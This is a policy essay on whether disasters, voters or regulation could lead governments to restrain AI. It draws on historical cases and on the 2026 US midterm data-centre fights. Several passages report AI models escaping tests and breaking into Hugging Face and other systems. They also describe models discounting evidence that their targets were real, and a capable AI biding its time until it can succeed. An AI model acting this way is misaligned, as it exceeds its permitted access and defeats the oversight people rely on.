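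Even a durable agency may prepare for the wrong threat. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government concentrated on homeland security and paid less attention to natural hazards. In work summarised by the Scholars Strategy Network, Birkland puts much of the blame for the failed response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 on that shift.

### When disasters have led countries to agree

One comparison of historical shocks, written with AI in mind, examines when such events lead to international agreements. It covers the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer, and COVID-19 and earlier epidemics. These are well-documented cases that people in AI policy already cite, and they were followed by varying amounts of cooperation. The comparison looks for what the more successful cases had in place beforehand and identifies five conditions: a clear cause,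 harm that crosses borders, shared interests, a ready remedy, and an institution that rivals trust enough to negotiate in.

The two nuclear accidents differed in most of these respects. In March 1979 a cooling failure at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted part of a reactor core. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, though about 140,000 people fled. Other governments asked for the American reports and some sent observers, but they signed no treaty, because the harm stayed in one country and that country could correct the faults itself. The American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body that December.

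Fallout from the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 spread across much of Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days after the explosion, before Moscow had admitted anything, and it could only have come from a reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had Soviet and Western members, and engineers and lawyers who could draft a treaty. Within five months, governments had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them. Chernobyl shows that a disaster can quickly produce binding international law, as people often point out, but neither convention restrained nuclear power. On the scale of measures for AI, they would sit close to disclosure.

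The ozone agreement restrained an industry without a disaster to prompt it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers fought off tighter controls for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, although nobody could point to large numbers of victims. By then the UN's environment programme had built a forum for the talks, the chemical company DuPont stood to profit from substitutes, and the Reagan administration, usually hostile to regulation, supported a strong treaty. Trade sanctions and a fund for poorer countries gave governments reasons to join. The treaty has since helped to eliminate about 98% of ozone-depleting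 substances compared with 1990.

COVID-19 did far more harm than any of these and led to a weaker agreement. Governments took more than three years to negotiate the World Health Organization's 2025 Pandemic Agreement, which has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States. Rich countries had bought up vaccines for their own people, despite a scheme to share them.

These conditions are better read as a checklist than as a law of politics. The cases are few and famous, the conditions overlap, and anyone who knows that countries signed can easily conclude that their interests "aligned". The 2011 Fukushima accident fits the list poorly. It received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear and the atomic agency still existed, but governments produced only a non-binding action plan.

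### Thalidomide and Fukushima

Disasters have sometimes led individual countries to impose real restrictions within months. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to women for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to a rare pattern of missing and shortened limbs in newborns. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it without better evidence.

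Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and by June 1962 his colleagues had greatly weakened his bill. In July the *Washington Post* ran Kelsey's story on its front page. Congress then strengthened the bill and passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October. Companies had been allowed to sell a new drug if the agency failed to object in time, but now they had to wait for approval and prove that the drug was effective as well as safe. Advocates of licensing want the same shift in the burden of proof for frontier AI.

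The law was an odd response to the disaster. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. Congress dropped the price measures that had been Kefauver's original purpose and passed a version of the bill it already had. If an AI disaster worked in the same way, the wording of the Sobel and Sanders–Casar bills could matter much more than their present chances of passing suggest, since a legislature in a hurry tends to use an existing text.

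Germany gave up nuclear power after a disaster that hurt nobody in Germany. A centre-left government had legislated in 2002 to close the reactors gradually. Angela Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, against strong public opposition. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima, in Japan. Within four days Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors offline. Two weeks later her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost six decades, to a coalition led by the Greens. In June parliament voted by a large majority to end nuclear power by 2022. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, slightly later than planned because of an energy crisis.

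All three of Kingdon's streams were present in Germany. The accident supplied the problem, the 2002 law supplied the remedy, and an angry electorate supplied the politics. France and Britain kept their reactors after the same accident. The disaster let German opponents of nuclear power win an argument they had been close to winning for years, but it had much less effect in countries where opponents were weak.

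### COVID-19 and risky virus research

The best-known argument against relying on warning shots compares AI with gain-of-function research, in which virologists make viruses more infectious or more deadly in the laboratory in order to study them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2022) in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, observed that a pandemic had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments were still nowhere near a global ban on such research. He considered this a far easier case than AI, because the research brought in little money and had few supporters. He argued that if governments couldn't ban it, nobody should expect them to stop an industry driven by enormous commercial forces.

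Thalidomide and COVID-19 make a useful pair, because both did harm across many countries and both arrived when a remedy was available.

| Condition | Thalidomide and the 1962 US drug law | COVID-19 and gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cause | Doctors tied the drug to a distinctive injury in 1961 | Experts still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory |
| Harm across borders | Children in dozens of countries | Nearly everyone |
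| Aligned interests | Drug companies objected, but by summer no politician wanted to defend lax testing | Few firms had money at stake, but many virologists valued the work, and Washington and Beijing blamed each other |
| Ready remedy | Kefauver's bill was already in the Senate | The US had paused funding for some of this work in 2014 |
| A body able to act | The Food and Drug Administration | National funding agencies, but no international inspectorate for laboratories |
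| What followed | A strict law within a year | No ban by 2022, then limits on US funding in 2025 |

The sharpest difference is in the first row. In 1962 there was no serious doubt about what had injured the children, whereas a legislator in 2021 could believe that COVID-19 came from a market, in which case the pandemic gave no new reason to restrict laboratories. Commenters on So8res's post made this objection. He and his colleague Rob Bensinger could answer it by citing other failures of the time. Bensinger pointed out that governments were also neglecting investment in vaccines, which would help whatever the origin of the virus.

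Later events weakened the example. In May 2025 Donald Trump, whose White House had embraced the laboratory theory, ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy, and an end to such funding in countries including China. The order was limited to federal funding and came more than five years after the outbreak. Still, it fits the idea that a clear cause matters, though the cause need only be clear to whoever holds power.

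Other replies questioned the inference itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, noted that governments sometimes do a hard thing well and an easier thing badly, so a single failure proves little. Evan Hubinger said he mainly hoped a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies that already worried about the risk, rather than lead to new laws. His hope may well be realistic, but such a change would not be government restraint.

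### Restraint without a disaster

Governments have also limited technologies that had not yet hurt anyone on a large scale. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. Scientists broadly complied. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work under strict containment, and the next year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments in 1976. The expected accidents didn't happen, and officials relaxed the rules over the following years. This was real restraint based on a forecast, but it was brief, scientists proposed it themselves, and the biotechnology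 industry hardly existed yet.

In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence, although no epidemic had escaped from an army laboratory. A smaller scare had come in March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, a chemical weapon. Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were much military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that continued American work would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972, and more than a hundred countries have since joined it. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme.

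Human cloning is the clearest example of governments imposing restraint without a disaster. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and the news prompted restrictions before any human had been harmed. Within weeks President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning humans. European countries signed a protocol against it in 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. Congress never passed a federal ban, because members who agreed on banning cloned babies could not agree about cloning embryos for research.

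One commenter on So8res's post recalls the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Cloned babies fit that description, and Nixon thought germ weapons did too. CFCs are the closest parallel to AI because they were profitable and in daily use, but manufacturers could sell a substitute. Nobody is offering a substitute for superintelligence with the same military and commercial advantages, although supporters of a ban argue that narrower AI systems could provide most of the benefits people want.

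Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint because they remember the wrong cases. He has collected dozens of examples of technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, often after others had thought them inevitable. The US gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft and on a nuclear ramjet missile. Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, roughly 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The Soviet leadership cancelled an early computer network that might have become a Soviet internet. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

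Maas argues that any such list must be too short, because rejected weapons leave less of a record than weapons that are built and used, often appearing only in a footnote or a classified file, if at all. Historians also tend to assume that a rejected technology would never have worked, so they don't count the decision as restraint. This is a good point, but it applies to disasters too, since near-misses that changed nothing are just as easy to forget. And a long list of abandoned projects is little help to a worried government unless it knows why people abandoned them. Many of Maas's examples were abandoned because of cost, bureaucratic rivalry or doubts about whether they would work, though some did reflect fear of the consequences, treaty commitments or public pressure.

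He doesn't claim that AI will be easy to restrain. Past technologies were easier to give up when they needed long and expensive work before anyone saw a return, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked them. Several competing companies develop AI, and they sell useful products at every stage of development. Governments have sometimes restrained a technology before it caused mass death, but there is no close precedent for halting one as profitable as AI with no replacement at hand.

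### What could go wrong with an AI warning shot

Each of these historical disasters left survivors who could change the law, but a superintelligent system that turned on people might leave none. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to switch it off. A disaster that people could learn from would almost have to come from a much weaker system. Officials might reasonably treat it as evidence about weak systems and respond with better passwords and stricter testing.

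This difficulty is less serious if AI systems improve gradually, because there could then be years in which some are capable enough to attempt something terrible but still flawed enough to fail. A failed attempt to seize a power grid, for example, would be hard to dismiss as an ordinary software fault. That period could be very short if capability jumps quickly, or if a system can recognise its own weakness and wait. Nobody knows how long it would last, so a policy that depends on it is risky.

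People may also disagree about how to interpret an AI disaster. Investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor, but after an AI-driven attack on a bank, they might have to divide the blame among the model's training, the company's safeguards, the customer who gave the model access and a criminal who misused it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where So8res posted, expects people to settle on explanations that don't blame AI in general, such as a wicked chief executive. People can also disagree about whether an event deserves alarm at all. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) treated the breach as a warning, while Lawfare accepted that it was real but saw the company as using it to advertise its models' power.

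*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, adds that people now get their news from such different sources that an event that might once have united a country can go unnoticed by much of it. Fears about AI also range from lost jobs to extinction, so different groups are watching for different warnings.

The same essay's main example is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The launch was a warning shot that frightened Americans who had paid little attention to earlier Soviet advances. Within a year Congress had passed a law putting large sums into science education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. The shock produced a race, and an AI incident could do the same if leaders took it mainly as proof of how powerful the technology had become.

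*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a race between two developers to explain how even a frightening incident could leave them racing. If a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally and is equally likely whichever of them finishes first, an incident that makes the catastrophe look worse lowers the value of winning and the value of losing by the same amount, so the advantage of winning does not change. If each side instead puts the risk at 10% when it wins and 20% when its rival wins, each extra unit of damage they expect from a catastrophe takes 0.1 from the value of winning and 0.2 from the value of losing, which makes racing more attractive. In the model, an incident helps only if it is bad enough for governments to change the rewards, for instance by making developers liable for the harm they risk. The result depends on the assumptions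 that the winner takes almost everything and that both sides expect somebody to finish.

Smaller incidents may not build towards action either. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compares them to the faults that investigators find after a plane crash or a factory explosion. There had usually been plenty of warnings, but because nothing terrible followed straight away, people with a reason to ignore them learned that they could. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a similar pattern in AI, in which a run of serious hacking incidents from November 2025 onwards drew little response until the Hugging Face break-in drew one. It suggests that people may have responded to the break-in partly because the companies themselves told them it mattered.

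That seems to conflict with Birkland's finding that governments learn from accumulated events. Both can be true, and which one holds may depend on whether anyone has the job of collecting the incidents and working out what they have in common. In November 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, recounts how the Pentagon's research agency responded by creating the first Computer Emergency Response Team. The team gave people somewhere to report attacks and get help with them, and the internet kept growing as fast as before.

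## The view that voters will force governments to act

After Fukushima, Angela Merkel dropped her own nuclear policy under much stronger pressure from voters, although Germany's reactors were no more dangerous than before. Some campaigners think voters could put governments under similar pressure over AI without waiting for a disaster. Politicians who doubt that AI threatens human survival would still have reason to act if they believed voters would throw out anyone who did nothing about it.

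### How voters can defeat a rich industry

American voters once helped ban an industry that the government relied on for money. The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893 and organised mainly through Protestant churches, judged candidates only on alcohol. It would back a Republican or a Democrat, even a heavy drinker, who voted the right way. In a close race the few per cent of voters who followed its advice could decide the result, so candidates in both parties gave way. In January 1919 the states ratified a constitutional amendment banning the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks. Brewing was a major industry, and taxes on alcohol had supplied roughly a third of federal revenue before the income tax arrived in 1913. The ban lasted until 1933, by which time the Depression had made the lost jobs and tax revenue look much more valuable.

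Prohibition is a poor precedent for restraining a technology because of predicted harm, since people could already see the harm alcohol did in every town. But it suggests that a determined minority can beat a profitable industry even when nobody offers a substitute for its product.

AI already worries people who organise and vote for other reasons. Workers worry about their jobs, households about their electricity bills and parents about their children, and many people who came to distrust technology companies because of social media see AI firms the same way. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates in 2026, met young union members in Michigan who were anxious about the careers they were just starting. Mamo thought voters were angry more because the world seemed to be "spinning faster and less and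 less in their control" than because of any one use of AI.

Candidates can earn some credit with everyone who has any of these worries by standing up to AI companies, without having to decide which worry is best founded. Local politicians who side with the companies can lose their seats, as has already happened in one American town. Two council members who had voted for a data centre there lost their primaries in 2026, and 68% of voters chose to remove a third member in a recall election on 1 September.

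### Opinion and salience

Voters can hold an opinion for years without it affecting how they vote. Political scientists call an issue's weight in that decision its salience. American gun law is the usual example. In early 2013, a few months after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favoured background checks on all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Most supporters of the checks based their votes on other issues, while a smaller number of gun owners would vote on gun law alone.

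Polls measure opinion better than salience, which is how much an issue affects people's votes. Someone who has never thought about superintelligence can still easily say whether companies should build it. To measure salience, a pollster has to find out how that person would choose between two candidates who also differ on taxes, abortion and immigration, and people are often poor judges of their own reasons for choosing a candidate.

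Polls on AI itself have produced fairly consistent results. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Of those asked, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. They were accepting delay as a side effect of regulation, though, not asking the government to impose it.

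That autumn the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only some of them could be counted on to support a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, because the rest would accept the technology if it met that condition.

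In a 2026 poll by the research firm Ipsos, more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats agreed that AI development should slow down. The question did not specify how much it should slow or who should slow it. When Ipsos asked people what was on their minds, AI and data centres did not come near the top, "at least not yet", according to its lead pollster, Alec Tyson.

### How wording moves the numbers

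There have been many more polls about data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI, than about superintelligence. The results vary greatly with the wording of the question. E&E News reported on a survey in which half of adults, and 49% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, supported a plan to build more data centres in the United States. When the question described a push by Donald Trump to develop AI by building data centres, support fell to 28% among Harris voters and from 36% to 15% among undecided voters. Many of these people were evidently responding to Trump rather than to data centres.

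Support for data centres also looks much weaker when people are asked about having one nearby. In August 2026, University of Massachusetts pollsters asked a representative sample of 1,000 adults about data centres in their own communities. They report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 65% were opposed, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Eleven months earlier, according to Fortune (2025), 44% of Americans had said they would welcome a data centre nearby. The two questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but opinion probably turned quickly.

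Most people who oppose data centres near their own homes seem to oppose them near other people's homes too. In a poll by Climate Power (2026), a campaign group, 52% of respondents opposed building them near anyone's home, and only 8% supported building them near where people live so long as they weren't near their own community. Another 16% would accept one in their own community as well, and the rest were unsure.

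Still, some of this opposition is shallow. When the Rainey Center, a think tank, told voters that modern data centres recycle their water, net support for them rose by 31 points. Opinions that change this much after one reassuring fact could change back just as easily when an opponent replies. These voters do not yet have the kind of conviction that the Anti-Saloon League relied on.

### A coalition with many demands

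Organisers have tried to join these groups into one movement. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a set of principles for the "emerging pro-human movement" (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the parents' group Parents RISE! and Progressive Democrats of America also signed, as did ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign to stop the most advanced AI development.

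The movement's most visible gathering was the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) listed Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, as speakers or participants. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to join AI event in Washington* (Combs, 2026) added labour leaders and Hollywood actors. Sanders and Bannon agree on very little else, and a politician of either party who wanted to oppose the AI companies could defend that position by pointing to one of them.

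On the same day, more than 50 organisations launched a permanent alliance called the Pro-Human AI Coalition, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". It plans to coordinate policy across states and countries, test which messages move people "from concern to action", and design its own AI systems. That aim does not require limiting how capable AI becomes, and a member could reasonably think that good consumer law would achieve it.

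The Anti-Saloon League had one demand, and any voter could check whether a legislator had met it. In the AI coalition, an actors' union wants protection against digital copies of its members, a parents' group wants safer chatbots, and ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence. A government could fully satisfy the actors and the parents without moving toward that ban. The coalition's breadth makes it hard to dismiss as a fringe, but it also lets legislators choose whichever demand is easiest to meet.

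Most people who have organised against AI in their own towns did so to stop a particular data centre. The Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* cites a count of at least 430 Facebook groups opposed to data centres, with a combined membership of more than 525,000. Some people will belong to several groups, but the movement is still large for an issue that hardly existed two years earlier.

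### The elections of 3 November 2026

Voters in the American midterms decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, across ten states according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Opponents of development won 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

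Ohio held 21 of the contests. Granville, Urbana and three other places banned data centres outright, while Sunbury, Defiance and two others banned any that used over 25 megawatts of power, a small fraction of what the largest AI sites draw. Several of the Ohio measures won more than 70% of the vote, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. They won Senate seats in Texas, South Carolina and Iowa and flipped at least five governorships, including those of Texas, Georgia and Ohio, according to *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026). *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the winners for governor in those three states had all taken a hard line on data centres. In Ohio's Senate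 race, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and beat him. The AI industry's political groups spent heavily but achieved little, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

It is much harder to say how many votes AI changed. Pollsters got very different answers from the same electorate, and the gaps closely match whether they measured opinion or salience. The 1% in the table comes from the Republican firm Cygnal, whose founder, Brent Buchanan, described it to a panel a week after the vote. The 3% comes from an NBC News poll that Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses. The exit-poll result comes from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

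| What the pollster asked about | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| What drove the respondent's vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of all the options | Mills |
| The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres | Reason |
| Whether data centres were a major factor in the vote | More than half agreed | CBS News |

A question that allows only one answer misses a voter's second and third concerns. It also separates concerns that overlap, since someone who blames a data centre for an electricity bill may well answer "the cost of living". The question about major factors can overstate a concern, because a voter can say yes to ten of them. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026), about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy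 (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues*, 2026). Garofalo also lists the war in Iran and American voters' habit of punishing the president's party at midterms. Edwards-Levy's *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (2026) found Democratic voters united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most. AI may have added to the victory, but Democrats would very probably have won without it.

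How people voted is better evidence than the reasons they gave pollsters. In the CBS exit polls, most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The issue mattered little to their vote, at least in a national race. When it was the only question on a local ballot, the same opposition was enough to win.

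Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who made data centres prominent in their adverts tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Candidates in difficult seats may have been more willing to try the issue, which would explain some of the difference. Reason attributes the result to Republicans turning against data centres as well, so that attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. In August, Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) had already found candidates in both parties running adverts against data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

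If both parties move towards what voters want on an issue, it stops deciding elections. A poll in which only 1% of voters based their vote on AI therefore doesn't disprove the view that voters will force governments to act. But supporting that view requires evidence that politicians have moved towards restraining advanced AI development, not just regulating the industry.

### What angry voters are asking for

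The evidence here is much less favourable. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces the ballot results to anger over utility costs and pollution. When the Massachusetts pollsters asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% raised the environment, often water, and 15% raised noise and other effects on their quality of life. A company can answer these complaints by paying for its own power supply, recycling its water and building further from homes, without changing anything about its AI.

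The winning candidates' proposals mostly fit this pattern. James Talarico, the new senator for Texas, wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres that may cost about $3.3 billion. Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, the newly elected governors of Georgia and Maine, have called for pauses on construction. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) names Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott, as the most prominent of the Democrats who had vowed to slow AI development. But according to Ruddock, during the campaign she called on Abbott to impose a moratorium on data centres until the Texas legislature could meet and pass restrictions. Construction could then resume under the terms lawmakers had set.

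Worries about jobs lead to yet other remedies. Mamo suggested training workers and perhaps regulating layoffs caused by AI, but admitted that nobody yet had robust answers. He also doubted that the votes against data centres amounted to a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment. His doubts matter more than an opponent's would because he works for the party that gained from the anger.

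Some voters did seem to object to more than the data centres themselves. People in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance, and Persily thought wider anxiety about AI was affecting how people saw them. After the election, respondents to Buchanan's poll put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on. The comparison suggests that they wanted AI companies regulated rather than AI development restrained, since Americans who want a crackdown on drug companies usually want lower prices and fewer abuses, and hardly any want medicine to stop improving.

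### Fewer data centres, less computing power

Supporters of the view can answer that voters' reasons don't matter if the result is slower AI development. Companies need compute to train frontier models and to run the experiments that improve them. If local bans and state pauses keep data centres from opening, companies will have less compute than they planned, whether the neighbours were worried about extinction or about their water. NPR notes that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, need to keep building data centres to continue developing AI. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election because investors took the threat seriously.

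A great many places would have to turn developers away to have this effect. A developer refused in Granville can look for a site in another county, or in another state if there is a statewide pause. Companies can also get more computing from the same power supply by putting newer chips in buildings they already have.

A real shortage of compute might still not slow the most dangerous work. Suppose a company uses 30 units of compute for research and 70 to serve customers, and had planned to grow to 150 units in the same proportions. If it cannot add any compute, it can still give research the planned 45 units by cutting what customers get to 55. It would lose revenue, which might eventually limit its research too, but the public would notice slower and more expensive chatbots long before the next frontier model was late. A legal cap on training, by contrast, would restrict the research directly.

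The fights over data centres may affect politics more than they affect compute. Sanders proposed a moratorium on data centres in March 2026 and a ban on superintelligence in September, and other politicians could make the same move from one to the other once they find that opposing the industry does them no political harm. Pressure from voters would then make politicians willing to act, and campaigners such as ControlAI would propose what to do. By mid-September, McDaniel (2026) had found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI development, though he did not expect them to move quickly.

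They would still face voters who care mainly about what happens near them. In the Rainey Center's poll, 48% wanted the United States to put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if companies built more data centres overseas as a result, while 28% wanted to make building at home easier. Moving a data centre abroad would resolve the larger group's concerns, but not those of people worried about superintelligence, because the same compute would then be in a place where American voters have no say.

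## The view that governments should regulate AI without restraining it

Legislators could do most of what voters asked for in November 2026 without limiting how capable AI becomes, and many people who have thought hard about AI believe they should go no further. Governments mostly act as if they agree. Britain turned down Sobel's bill in September, and Donald Trump has refused calls for a slowdown. But people hold this position for different reasons, and a reply to one reason may not answer another.

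### The cost of delay

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has consistently argued for light-touch rules. When Sanders wrote to three AI companies in the summer of 2026 calling for a pause, Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, used one of the senator's own examples to argue against it. Sanders had cited a Stanford team that made new viruses with the help of AI. Those viruses attack bacteria, including strains that had become resistant to a natural virus of the same kind, so they might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. A pause that stopped such work would also harm people, though nobody could identify them.

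An article in Lawfare points out that the losses could also compound, because new ideas build on earlier ones. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. If AI that can do human work ends up driving most economic growth, stopping AI would stop most progress in everything else. One commenter replies that growth would still pass 5% a year if AI stopped improving in 2027, because firms would keep fitting existing AI into robots and other machines.

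Cato's writers accept some rules for AI. Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, would start from existing laws, avoid a patchwork of state rules, and add narrow rules for specific problems such as cybersecurity. She compares predicting AI's course in 2026 to predicting the internet's in 1996. Londoño, in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), opposes licensing but supports voluntary testing of models by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release.

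Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who takes the danger seriously, makes the most careful version of the argument about lost benefits. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to start the worry about uncontrollable AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because age and disease will kill everyone now alive without some great advance in medicine. Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we count only the interests of people who already exist.

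About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1% of the world's population. If a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, then by a rough calculation a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today only if the extra safety research cuts the chance of killing everybody by about one percentage point or more. If the first year of a pause cut the risk from 20% to 15%, waiting would be an easy choice. But if the tenth year cut it only from 5.2% to 5.1%, the delay would be expected to lose more lives than it saved.

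Counting future generations changes the answer, because they would lose everything if humanity went extinct and almost nothing if superintelligence were delayed. Bostrom leaves them out on purpose. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that choosing the best timeline overall would mean weighing important factors he doesn't cover. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objects as one of the existing people Bostrom does consider. He is 58, thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65, and finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Someone who shares his fears and thinks safety research could reduce the danger quickly can use Bostrom's calculations to argue for waiting.

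Campaigners for a ban instead propose to forbid less. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* accepts much of what Cato writes about benefits. It counts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and agents that write software among the things America would be foolish to give up, and it proposes prohibiting only superintelligence. This answers Londoño's example fairly well, since specialised tools for biology could stay legal, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, who expects the greatest benefits from the systems that a ban would forbid. ControlAI's British draft would also restrict automated AI research, even well short of superintelligence.

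### Three years without a catastrophe

Writers who favor light regulation also doubt the danger of advanced AI. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Castro (2025) writes that calls for a ban "rest on speculation, not evidence" and that today's systems are "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". He would rely on oversight such as audits and incident monitoring.

In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier argue against a pause by pointing to what happened after an earlier call for one. In March 2023 an open letter, which gathered just over 31,000 signatures, asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies sped up instead. Koopman and Frazier observe that three years later, AI systems had not seized critical infrastructure, copied themselves without human help or destabilised governments.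 They think safety improved because companies released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that a pause would have prevented this learning.

That record counts against predictions of disaster by 2026, but it is weak evidence about a small risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% a year, there would still be a 97% chance of going three years without one. Learning from use is limited too, because it works only if someone is still able to fix the product after it fails.

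Castro also wrote before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, and his line about autonomous threats now holds up poorly. Londoño wrote afterwards and has a better answer to the break-in. He blames the incidents at Anthropic and Meta on testers who had given models internet access by mistake. He grants that OpenAI's incident was a stronger case of lost control, but he would respond with better test environments. He argues that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders, because attackers can make up for weaker models with more labour.

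He is right to worry about defenders. But although the testers' mistake let the models reach the internet, it doesn't excuse what the models did there. In September Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

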